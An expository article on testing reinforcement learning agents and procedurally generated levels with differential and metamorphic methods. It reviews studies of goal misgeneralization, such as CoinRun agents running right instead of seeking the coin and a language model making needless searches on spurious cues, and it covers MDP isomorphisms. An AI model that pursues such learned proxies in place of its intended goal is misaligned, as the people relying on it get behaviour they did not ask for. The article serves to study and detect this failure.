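# Differential and metamorphic testing of procedural environment generators

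## Level generators and the two testing methods

Differential testing and metamorphic testing are software engineering methods for finding faults in a program when its correct output can't be specified beforehand. A differential test gives the same input to two programs that should agree and compares their outputs. A metamorphic test gives one program two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as expected.

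Researchers can apply the same comparisons to an agent, a system that has learned by trial and error to act in game levels or simulated rooms. A program called a procedural environment generator often creates those levels, and it leaves patterns in them that its programmers never meant to be part of the task. An agent may learn to rely on such a pattern instead of the goal. It will then still score well on new levels from the same generator, so a tester can't detect the problem from those scores alone.

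### How a seed becomes a level

A good example is CoinRun, a small platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In every level, a character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and between them are deadly obstacles, some fixed and some moving. The only reward is a fixed positive one for collecting the coin. The level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

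The rest of the level varies with a single number, the seed. The generator first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, each equally likely. The difficulty controls how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. Further draws set details such as the type and position of each obstacle. Because the seed fixes all these draws, the same seed always produces the same level. There are 2³² possible seeds (about 4.3 billion). None of the draws affects which end of the level the coin is at.

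All this holds for only one version of the generator at a time. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, included a slightly changed CoinRun in Procgen, a suite of 16 generated games. The first release of CoinRun showed the character's velocity as two small squares in a corner of the image. The Procgen release leaves them out, which makes the game much harder. The *Procgen Benchmark* documentation advises experimenters to pin an exact version of the library and lists known faults. In about 7 percent of the levels of Jumper, another game in the suite, the character appears on top of an obstacle or the goal, and the episode ends after one action. The maintainers have left the bug in so that published results stay reproducible.

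Other generators are also short procedures with some random steps and some fixed ones. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) describes one for a game modelled on the dungeons of *The Legend of Zelda*. The generator builds a maze, removes some walls at random, puts the player on a random empty tile, and then places the key, the exit and the enemies at random but far from the player. The paper's generator for a *Frogger*-like game puts the player in the lowest empty row and the goal in the highest.

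Such rules have sensible purposes, mostly to keep levels playable and non-trivial, but each also puts a pattern into every level. An incidental regularity is a pattern that comes from how the generator was written and is not part of the intended task. If it also predicts where the goal is or which action is rewarded, it is a cue, which an agent could follow instead of the goal. It is not always clear whether a pattern is incidental. In a game about crossing a road upwards, for example, it is hard to say whether "the goal is at the top" is an accident of the generator or the task itself.

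### States, actions and return

At each time step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The state is the full situation of the game, and the observation is the part of it that the agent receives. In CoinRun the observation is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels centred on the character, which usually leaves much of the level out of view.

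The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, nearly always a neural network. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, give the usual formal version: a policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less:

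r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. Cobbe and colleagues set γ to 0.999 for CoinRun, where an optimal agent takes between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. A coin reached at step 50 therefore adds about 95% of its nominal reward to the return, and one reached at step 500 adds about 61%.

In CoinRun, the return depends only on whether and when the agent takes the coin. If a policy that looks for the coin and one that just runs to the right-hand end while dodging obstacles are equally quick, they earn the same return on every level the generator can produce, so nothing in training favours the first. Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents that had learned to move right instead of seeking the coin, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralization.

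### From fixed games to generated levels

Before generated levels became common, researchers usually trained and tested an agent on the same game, often an Atari title from the Arcade Learning Environment. An agent in a fixed game meets nearly the same states repeatedly, so it can do well by memorizing what to press. Justesen and colleagues trained an agent on a single human-designed Zelda level, where it averaged 6.97 points out of a possible 8. On the four other human-designed levels it averaged between −0.58 and 0.07, and on three of those four it scored lower than an agent pressing buttons at random.

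Cobbe and colleagues ran a related experiment on Procgen. They trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, in which finishing a level led to the next. The agents became competent on the first several levels in most of the games, but shuffling the sequence showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

A generator offers an easy remedy, because the experimenter can train on some seeds and test on others. With one of the network designs that Cobbe and colleagues tried in CoinRun, agents trained on 100 levels solved 99.4 percent of those levels and 66.6 percent of unseen ones. Agents trained on an unbounded supply of levels solved 98.1 percent of training levels and 98.3 percent of unseen ones.

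Overfitting to particular levels had disappeared, though. Justesen and colleagues warn that an agent can also overfit to the generator's whole distribution, and their results on a Frogger-like game suggest that this happens. An agent trained on levels of gradually rising difficulty won 57 percent of its games on the hardest generated levels but none on the five human-designed levels, which the researchers considered comparable in difficulty. Finding out which features of the generated levels the agent had come to depend on takes a different kind of test.

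### The oracle problem

Any test needs a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether the observed behaviour is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. The oracle problem is that many programs have no usable oracle. A standard example is a program that finds the shortest route through a large network. Anyone can check that its answer is a route, but confirming that no shorter one exists may mean checking every alternative, and the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the size of the network.

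Game levels have the same problem, or a worse one. Procgen offers 15 actions at each step, so even 50 steps allow 15⁵⁰ action sequences, about 6 × 10⁵⁸. Many of these may be good, and nobody has a list of the good ones. Cobbe and colleagues could not easily work out even the highest practical score for two Procgen games, StarPilot and FruitBot, so they used the score of an agent trained for 8 billion time steps, 40 times their usual budget, with larger batches.

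The return is a partial oracle, since a CoinRun agent that misses the coin has not done what it should. However, the agent may have failed because the level was unsolvable. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99 percent of the levels in each game are solvable, but they do not guarantee it. A more serious problem is that an agent that reaches the coin gets the same return whether it was pursuing the coin or the right-hand wall.

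### Metamorphic testing

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) observed in *Metamorphic Testing* that testers usually give no further attention to a test that reveals no error, although its input and output still carry information about the program. They proposed using such tests to build new ones, chosen so that a likely error would show up as a mismatch between the old and new results.

*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) introduces the idea with the sine function. A program returns −0.5365 for sin(12), with the angle in radians. Few people could say offhand whether that is right. But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the tester runs the program again on π − 12, which is about −8.858. If the two outputs differ by more than rounding error, the program is faulty. The tester learns this without knowing the true value of either sine, but does not learn which output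 is wrong.

Twenty years after the first report, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field, gave the definition in general form. Let f be the function that a program P is supposed to compute. A metamorphic relation is a necessary property of f over two or more inputs x₁, …, xₙ and their outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). Formally it is a set

R ⊆ Xⁿ × Yⁿ,

where X is the space of inputs and Y the space of outputs. The tester picks the first few inputs freely (the source inputs) and constructs the rest from them (the follow-up inputs), using the source outputs too if the relation calls for it. The test then consists of running P on all the inputs and checking whether R still holds with P in place of f. If it fails, the tester has found a violation. For sine, n is 2, the follow-up input is x₂ = π − x₁, and the outputs must be equal.

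Metamorphic relations can require something other than equal outputs. Segura and colleagues give the example of a search engine, where adding a keyword to a query should never increase the number of results. Simple relations can also be effective. In one of the most productive, according to the 2018 review by Chen and colleagues, testers deleted all the statements in a C program that a given input never reaches. The compiled program must behave as before on that input, and this check uncovered more than 100 faults in two widely used compilers.

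Satisfying a metamorphic relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. For example, a sine program that returns 0 for every input satisfies sin(x) = sin(π − x), and so does one that returns sin(x) + 1. Violations are therefore more informative than passes. Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts every correct behaviour and sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, so a valid metamorphic relation is complete but not sound. Using several dissimilar relations helps detect more faults. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on six programs in which three to six diverse relations, on average, caught at least 90 percent of the faults that a full oracle could detect.

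Applying metamorphic testing to agents requires deciding what counts as input and output. Tappler and colleagues treat states as inputs and actions as outputs. A coarser choice is to treat a whole level as the input and the resulting episode, or just its return, as the output. The test then compares the agent's results on a source level and a follow-up level. For instance, Procgen has a setting that replaces the painted backgrounds with plain black, and one might expect an agent that takes the coin in a level to take it again when the background is black.

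The weak point is that we only "might expect" the relation to hold for an agent. The relation for sine follows from the definition of sine, but an agent has no such formula, so its relation depends on someone's judgement about what the task is and what should not affect it.

### Differential testing

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes a method that McKeeman and his colleagues used to test compilers at the computer maker Digital. A generator wrote random programs in C, and a test harness fed each one to several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler crashed, ran forever or produced a program with different output, the team had a possible bug. For example, one compiler evaluated the condition `if (1.1)` as false, although C treats every nonzero number as true. Comparison with a correct compiler is enough to flag such an error, without anyone working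 out in advance what the random program should print.

A disagreement between compilers may not be a bug, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler and two different answers can both be right. McKeeman had to filter out such cases. Differential testing also misses errors that all the compilers share. How much this matters depends on whether independent teams make independent mistakes. The compiler researcher Regehr raised this question after his group had reported some 300 compiler bugs found by this method.

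McKeeman also suggests comparing an old compiler with its replacement, as well as comparing competing compilers, and flagging every result that has changed, correct or not. A similar comparison would suit a level generator with several releases.

Chen and colleagues state in their 2018 review that differential testing is not a special case of metamorphic testing. A metamorphic relation needs different inputs, whereas a differential test runs the same input through different programs.

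### What to vary and what to hold fixed

Testing on held-out seeds differs from both methods. The experimenter compares average scores on the training levels with average scores on new, unrelated levels. Both sets share every regularity of the generator. The CoinRun agents scored 98.1 percent in training and 98.3 percent in testing, but the coin was at the far right of every level in both sets. The similar scores are therefore no evidence about whether the agents were following the coin.

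Adversarial noise also differs from metamorphic testing in that it falsifies what the agent observes. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for testing policies, gives the example of a simulated spaceship that an agent has to land. A metamorphic test might double the gravity and expect the agent to use more thrust. An adversarial test falsifies the altitude reading, and the ship crashes because the agent fires its engine too late. The agent in the adversarial test may have acted correctly for the altitude it was given. A failure in a metamorphic test on levels can't be explained this way, because the test changes the world without falsifying the agent's observations of it.

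An experimenter has three things to hold fixed or vary: the agent, the generator and the level.

| Test | Agent | Generator | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds | same | same | new and unrelated |
| Metamorphic test | same | same | changed in a known way |
| Differential test of two agents | different | same | same |
| Differential test of two generator versions | same | different | same seed, perhaps not the same level |
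| Adversarial noise | same | same | same, with false observations |

The entry for two generator versions is awkward because a seed has meaning only for the generator that uses it, whereas a C program is the same text for every compiler. One extra random draw early in the generator's code can change everything that follows, so seed 7 may produce unrelated levels in the old and new releases. An experimenter who changes the generator will therefore often change the level too, in ways they did not choose.

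## How agents come to follow a regularity of the generator

A regularity of a generator is incidental if a level without it would still pose the intended task. If CoinRun placed the coin halfway along the level, the task would still be to collect it, so the coin's usual place at the right-hand end is incidental. The presence of a coin is not incidental, because without one there is nothing to collect.

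An incidental regularity can serve as a cue only if it predicts where the goal is or which action earns reward, and the agent can detect it in its observations. If every CoinRun level had the same blue sky, the sky would be an incidental regularity but not a cue, because it would not help the agent find the coin. Whether a regularity is a cue therefore depends on the generator version, the agent's observations and the task.

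### A maze with eight dead ends

In a toy example, the generator builds a maze from each seed. Each maze has eight dead ends, all at different distances from the start, and the generator always puts the goal in the farthest one. The agent sees the whole maze and has time to walk to only one dead end. It scores 1 if the goal is there and 0 if not.

Suppose a generator always places the goal in the farthest dead end. A policy that walks to the goal and a policy that walks to the farthest dead end, whatever is in it, will take the same route in every level, so both score 100 percent on every seed.

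Now suppose the generator picks the goal's dead end uniformly at random from all eight. A still scores 100 percent. B reaches the goal only when the generator picks the farthest dead end, which happens 12.5 percent of the time. B can't collect the goal on the way there, because the route to one dead end never runs through another.

### Why held-out seeds cannot help

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a definition that covers the general case. They treat the intended goal and the cue as two reward functions, R and R̃. Let V^R(π; θ) be the return that policy π can expect in level θ under R. The level is non-distinguishing if

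argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ).

A level is distinguishing if some policy follows the cue perfectly but earns less than the best possible return for the goal. Every level of the original toy generator is non-distinguishing, so every policy that is best at following the cue is also best at reaching the goal. With random placement, seven levels in eight are distinguishing, and B earns no reward in any of them.

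If a generator produces only non-distinguishing levels, a perfect cue-follower and a perfect goal-seeker earn the same return on every seed, including held-out seeds, as in CoinRun. A larger test set does not help, because this is true for any number of seeds.

### Three failures that look similar

Testing on held-out levels reveals overfitting to particular seeds, and training on more levels fixes it. In Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, 4,000 training levels brought the gap between training and held-out performance under 2 points. But adding levels does not help when the agent relies on a cue that every new level also contains.

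If the designer of the toy maze had mistakenly rewarded reaching the farthest dead end, B would earn full reward even when the goal was elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) distinguishes this fault, a misspecified reward, from a misgeneralized goal by how the agent scores on the reward that trained it. An agent with a misspecified reward behaves badly but scores well, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly. The low score appears only in distinguishing levels, so someone has to produce such levels.

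An agent can also score low because it is simply incompetent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, a partner bot often accompanied the agent and visited the spheres in the right order. When the researchers turned the agent's visual input upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is incompetence. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around all the obstacles, collecting repeated penalties and scoring lower than an agent acting at random.

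Langosco and colleagues also propose a formula for the distinction. Let τ be the path an agent takes in a test level. They define p_agt(τ) as the probability of τ if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals, and p_dev(τ) as its probability if the agent is following a simple rule that maps each observation to a move, averaged over many such rules. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if its test reward is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

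They tried the formula on artificial paths in a 20 by 20 grid. For paths that led straight to the goal's old position, −log p_agt was 14.1 and −log p_dev was 30, so the goal-directed explanation was far more probable. For paths that wandered at random until they met a familiar route, the values were 72 and 69, so the simple rules were the better explanation. The researchers acknowledge the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. In their other experiments, they judged competence by watching what the agents did.

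### CoinRun with the coin moved

Those experiments are the original evidence that trained agents can behave like policy B. Langosco and colleagues trained each agent from scratch on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, unless they state otherwise. In the CoinRun training levels, the coin was in its usual place beside the wall at the right-hand end. For the test, the researchers moved it to a random place that the character could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

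A raw score hides much of this, because a character running to the right often bumps into the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, while a crude script that cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50 percent. The agent's small advantage may come only from its skill with monsters and lava. In one level the paper shows, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

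It is less clear whether such an agent is completely indifferent to the coin. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed it less often than they would have missed an invisible coin, which suggests a slight attraction. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found signs of indifference in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert agent and trained a second policy to decide when. Given the game image, the second policy called the expert 11.4 percent of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. Given only the first agent's internal features, it called the expert 6.1 percent of the time with a coin present and 13.4 percent of the time without one. The researchers concluded that the features don't represent the coin at all. This evidence is indirect, though, because the second policy did well by calling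 for help near ledges and may not have needed information about the coin.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in a fixed share of the training levels. A share of just 2 percent greatly reduced how often the agents ran past the coin, and larger shares reduced it further.

Shah and colleagues replicated the CoinRun result with a different learning algorithm, a network with memory, ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes. They widened the coin's range of positions in every level, instead of moving it anywhere in a few levels. Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20 percent of the level later collected coins anywhere in it. Most of their training levels therefore broke the old rule, but only slightly.

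### The cheese in the corner

In Maze, another Procgen game, a mouse looks for cheese, which the published generator puts at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues changed the generator to always put the cheese in the upper right corner and trained agents on those levels. When they put the cheese back at random spots, the agents ignored it and went to the corner.

The researchers also trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. The agents did better on fully random levels as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

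This result is less encouraging than the one in CoinRun, where a fifth of the level was enough. The layout of the games may explain the difference. An agent that has learned to take coins near the right-hand end will come across most other coins on its way there, but a mouse heading for a corner may never pass the cheese.

### What decides between goal and cue

If the goal and the cue earn the same return, the return cannot determine which of them the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer whichever is easier to learn, either because it uses simpler features or because the agent meets it more often. A later study of another of their experiments shows that chance also plays a part.

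Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where a yellow diagonal line at a random spot replaced the cheese. In the test, each maze contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agents went for the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to it). Following colour was a mistake if the designer wanted the agents to reach lines, but correct if the designer wanted them to reach yellow things.

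*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports a flaw in the design. The game shrinks its image from 512 to 64 pixels a side before the agent receives it. This erased the red line in about half the levels but the gem in only about a fifth, so the agents often had no line to choose.

The researchers built a simpler maze in which both objects stayed visible and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. But when the researchers made the line green, many agents preferred the line. This seems to happen because the agent receives colour as separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid. Agents that had come to rely on the green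 grid then went for a green line, and agents that relied on the red grid went for the gem.

The cue was therefore not quite colour in the ordinary sense, and the choice of grid was arbitrary enough to change between training runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to find a red line, which appeared in only one grid, and then gave them a choice between a yellow line and a red gem. The agents split about evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

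A cue can also concern what to do rather than where to go. Langosco and colleagues built a game called Keys and Chests, in which the agent walks through a maze, collects keys and uses one to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good habit. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so only half the keys were useful. The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed their inventory.

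Shah and colleagues found a similar habit in a game where the agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, and this single setting meant that monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not.

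### Published and planted regularities

Of the four regularities that Langosco and colleagues tested, only the position of the coin was in the published generator.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agents did | Source of the regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | coin at the right-hand end | coin at a random place | ran to the right-hand end | published generator |
| Maze, corner | cheese in the upper right corner | cheese at a random place | went to the corner | planted |
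| Maze, objects | one yellow line | a yellow gem and a red line | took the gem 89% of the time | planted |
| Keys and Chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected every key | planted |

Cobbe and colleagues list the layout, the artwork and the places where objects appear among the many things that the published Procgen generators randomize. The placement of CoinRun's coin is an exception. Keys and Chests is adapted from a Procgen game called Heist, which has a different aim. *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Heist as a maze with a gem behind a network of locked doors.

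The planted cases show that agents readily learn a cue when there is one, but they give little evidence of how many generators in ordinary use contain a cue that agents follow. Shah and colleagues have the same reservation about most of their own examples, and suggest measuring what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause trouble when varied. In one of their examples, the agent with the partner bot, nobody planted the cue, because the bot's reliability was already part of the environment.

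### How many exceptions it takes

A real generator's regularity may have occasional exceptions. Suppose the toy generator places the goal at random in a share α of its levels and in the farthest dead end otherwise. B then fails in seven-eighths of the random levels, so its score is 1 − 7α/8. With α at 2 percent, B scores 98.25 percent and A scores 100. Held-out seeds now show a difference between the policies, but someone who has only B would see a score of about 98 percent and probably be satisfied.

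Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version, in which returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If the share of distinguishing levels is no more than ε, at least one policy within that margin follows the cue perfectly. The theorem shows only that training could end at such a policy, so experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

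Their experiments used small grid mazes and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 percent. In a corner maze and a version of Keys and Chests, agents followed the cue until the share reached about 10 percent. In a maze where the cheese normally lay on a dish, 1 percent was enough for agents to go for the cheese instead of the dish. The researchers point out that Langosco and colleagues tried no share between zero and 2 percent in CoinRun, so the threshold there may be even lower.

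The agent's behavior depends on the share of exceptions among the levels it trains on, which can differ from the share the generator produces. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that repeat the levels on which the agent falls farthest short of the best return. With these methods, a generator that produced 1 percent exceptions was enough in the corner maze. But a method that only repeats levels cannot raise that share if the generator never produces an exception.

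### A cue for using a search engine

The same thing can happen outside games. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available language model, on 1,000 questions, with access to web search and a Python interpreter. Half the questions were factual, for which search helps, and half were mathematics problems, for which code helps. The reward depended only on the final answer.

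In each training run, the researchers added one fixed piece of text to every factual question but not to the mathematics problems. One text looked like a reference to a web index, one was a tag with the word "reference", and one was an instruction to put the answer between answer tags. None of these texts affects whether a question needs a search.

Yang and colleagues ran a metamorphic test, although they do not use the term. They gave the model each mathematics problem with and without the added text and compared how often it searched, which the text should not have affected. With the web-index text, the search rate rose from 0.9 to 40.1 percent on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems not used in training, and from 2.7 to 22.6 percent on problems from DeepMath, the collection that supplied the training problems. For models trained without any added text, the rate never rose by more than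 1.8 percentage points.

The researchers also tried the reverse, adding programming-themed texts to the mathematics problems, but this caused no comparable rise in Python use on factual questions. During training, the model had improved from about 45 to 75 percent correct on the factual questions but had hardly improved at mathematics. Yang and colleagues infer that a cue comes to prompt the use of a tool only if the model has learned to use that tool well. The meaning of the text also matters, since the rate of needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points when they added the programming texts to the factual questions.

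They then weakened the link between cue and tool, using the text about answer tags. The left-hand column shows what percentage of the training questions with that text were factual.

| Link between cue and search | Rise in searches, DeepMath | Rise in searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
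| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut is clear at 80 percent and mostly gone at 70. Each row comes from a single training run, so exactly where the drop occurs is uncertain. Yang and colleagues leave open whether it would occur at the same point for other cues or with longer training.

### Why 2 percent helped in one case and 20 percent did not cure the other

A link of 80 percent means that 20 percent of the questions with the cue were exceptions. The language model still used the shortcut with that many exceptions, whereas 2 percent made a large difference in CoinRun. The contrast is partly a matter of wording, because exceptions weakened the language model's shortcut long before they eliminated it. The first 10 percent nearly halved the effect on DeepMath. The difference is still large enough to need an explanation, and there are at least three possible ones.

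The most obvious factor is how much reward an agent loses by following the cue when it is wrong. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gets no reward. A language model that makes a needless search can ignore the result and still answer correctly, so training hardly penalizes the habit. If the toy maze is changed so that the agent has time to visit all eight dead ends, an agent that tries the farthest one first and then the others finds the goal in every level. However many exceptions there are, its only penalty is the discount for arriving late.

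The figures mostly fit the cost explanation. With the web-index text, searches on GSM8K rose by 39.2 points while accuracy fell by only 1.4. With the answer-tag text, accuracy fell by 11.8 points, so that cue may have been more harmful, though the instruction itself could have caused the drop. When the researchers subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that another model judged unnecessary, the effect of all three texts nearly disappeared. The explanation predicts this, but the penalty may just have made the model search less in general.

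The amount of training also differed. CoinRun episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so 200 million steps contain at least 200,000 episodes. With random coins in 2 percent of levels, an agent would see roughly 4,000 exceptions or more. The language model trained for 30 rounds of 64 questions each, or about two passes through the 1,000 questions. If 500 of them carried the cue, a link of 80 percent meant 100 exceptions, each seen about twice.

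Finally, the language model had already learned from a large amount of text in which references and web sources appear together. The weak effect of the programming texts suggests that this earlier training made the cue more effective. The CoinRun agents began with random weights and had no earlier associations.

No experiment has separated these explanations, and even together they don't account for every result. The grid-maze agents of Abdel Sadek and colleagues also began with random weights and lost the reward when they followed the cue to the wrong place, yet they needed about 10 percent of exceptions in the corner maze. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun may therefore not be enough for other generators, even among simple games.

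## What it means for a level transformation to preserve the task

A tester can separate a cue from the goal by changing an existing level, but then has to know what a correct agent would do in the changed level. That depends on what the change preserved, and "the same task" can mean three different things.

| Change | What stays the same | What a correct agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | the decision problem, apart from the names of its states and actions | earns the same return, with its actions renamed | mirroring a maze |
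| Repainting | everything except the appearance | takes the same actions | swapping a painted background for plain black |
| Rerouting | the goal | reaches the goal, perhaps by another route and for a different return | moving the coin |

Task preservation needs more than one definition, as one written for language models shows. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) count a change to a problem as preserving if the original and changed versions have the same correct solutions. This works for a physics question, whose solution is an answer. The solution to a maze is a sequence of moves, and mirroring the maze usually makes that sequence fail, although the mirrored maze is the same problem in any sense a designer would care about. The requirement that no new solutions appear is still worth keeping, because it excludes changes such as removing a wall,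 which leaves every old route open but may add routes that would have failed before. Such a change is a relaxation and needs a different relation.

One of the same study's eight transformations adds a contrast with another scenario or a common misconception. The researchers say it does not strictly preserve meaning and that they included it as a control. It disrupted all four families of models they tested and lowered scores by up to 0.45 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The scores can't show how much of that drop came from faults in the models and how much from the changed question.

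### Renaming states and actions

Researchers usually model a level as a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the expected reward R(s, a). Ravindran and Barto, in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, define when two such processes are the same up to names, or isomorphic. They give the definition for a wider class in which actions can last for different lengths of time. In the simpler case, where every action takes one step, levels M and M′ are isomorphic if there is

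- a one-to-one matching f between the states of M and the states of M′, and
- for each state s, a one-to-one matching g_s between the actions available in s and those available in f(s),

such that for all states s and s′ and all actions a

P′(f(s), g_s(a), f(s′)) = P(s, a, s′) and R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a).

The subscript on g_s means that the renaming of actions may depend on the state. Two levels are interchangeable in a test only if f also matches their starting states.

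Renaming the actions in any policy for M gives a policy for M′. Each path through M then has a corresponding path through M′ with the same probability and rewards, so the two policies earn the same expected return. Because this holds for every policy, the best possible expected return is also the same in both levels. An agent that plays both levels optimally must therefore earn the same expected return in each, which testers can use as a metamorphic relation.

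### A mirrored grid worked by hand

In the grid below, S is the start, G the goal and # a wall. The agent can move left, right, up or down, and stays in place if it hits a wall or the edge. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

```
original       mirrored

. . . .        . . . .
S . # G        G # . S
```

Let (x, y) be the cell in column x from the left and row y from the bottom. Mirroring sends (x, y) to (5 − x, y), swaps the actions left and right, and leaves up and down unchanged.

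The conditions for an isomorphism are easy to check cell by cell. In the original level, an agent at (2, 1) that moves right hits the wall at (3, 1) and stays put. Mirroring maps (2, 1) to (3, 1) and "right" to "left". In the mirrored level, an agent at (3, 1) that moves left hits the wall at (2, 1) and also stays put, so the probabilities match. If left and right were not swapped, the probabilities would differ, because moving right from (3, 1) in the mirrored level takes the agent to (4, 1).

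One shortest route through the original, with its mirror image, is:

| Step | Original cell | Move | Mirrored cell | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | right | (4, 1) | left |
| 2 | (2, 1) | up | (3, 1) | up |
| 3 | (2, 2) | right | (3, 2) | left |
| 4 | (3, 2) | right | (2, 2) | left |
| 5 | (4, 2) | down | (1, 2) | down |

Both routes earn the reward on the fifth step, so both returns are 0.9⁴, or about 0.656.

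There are standard terms for what changed and what did not. van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, write L for a transformation of a function's inputs and K for the corresponding transformation of its outputs. A function h is invariant if

h(L[x]) = h(x)

and equivariant if

h(L[x]) = K[h(x)].

Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which K does nothing. In the grid, the best return obtainable from a cell is invariant under mirroring. The agent's action probabilities should be equivariant, with a K that swaps the entries for left and right. Suppose that at the start of the original level an agent's probabilities for left, right, up and down are (0, 0.8, 0.2, 0). At the start of the mirrored level they should be (0.8, 0, 0.2, 0). An agent whose probabilities stayed the same would mostly push against the right-hand edge, but a test for unchanged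 probabilities would pass it and reject an agent that had correctly swapped left and right.

A tester can't fairly expect even equivariance, because an optimal agent may not have it. The original grid has another shortest route, which goes up first and then right three times. An agent could go right first in the original and up first in the mirrored level. It would earn the optimal return of 0.656 in both, but its actions would not be equivariant. Van der Pol and colleagues prove equivariance only for policies built by solving a smaller problem that merges equivalent situations, then mapping the solution back in a way that treats equivalent actions equally. Other optimal policies may break ties in any way. Comparing returns is therefore the safer test, and a difference in action probabilities is at most a reason to look closer.

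### Irrelevant details and imperfect symmetry

An isomorphism matches states one to one, which rules out changes that add something to the level. A homomorphism allows f to send several states to the same one. The condition on rewards stays as it was, and the condition on probabilities becomes

P′(f(s), g_s(a), f(s′)) = Σ P(s, a, s″),

where the sum runs over every state s″ that f sends to the same place as s′.

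Suppose a tester adds a bird that hops at random between two branches and touches nothing. Every state of the old level now has two versions, one for each branch, and f maps both to the original state. If the agent moves right, it reaches the next cell with the bird on either branch, each with probability ½. Under f, these two outcomes merge into one with probability 1, as in the old level. Ravindran and Barto proved that an optimal policy for the merged problem gives an optimal policy for the full one, and *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) cites a later result that the same correspondence preserves the values of all policies. A correct agent should earn the same return with the bird as without it.

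The bird qualifies because nothing else in the level depends on it. Other additions are less clear. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) tested five models that turn camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a simulated robot. One relation states that an extra object far from the target should not alter the robot's path, but in the experiment they put the object only 10 centimetres from the target. This relation produced the highest violation rate in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, even at the most lenient setting. A detour might be reasonable with an object that close, so some of those violations may not be faults.

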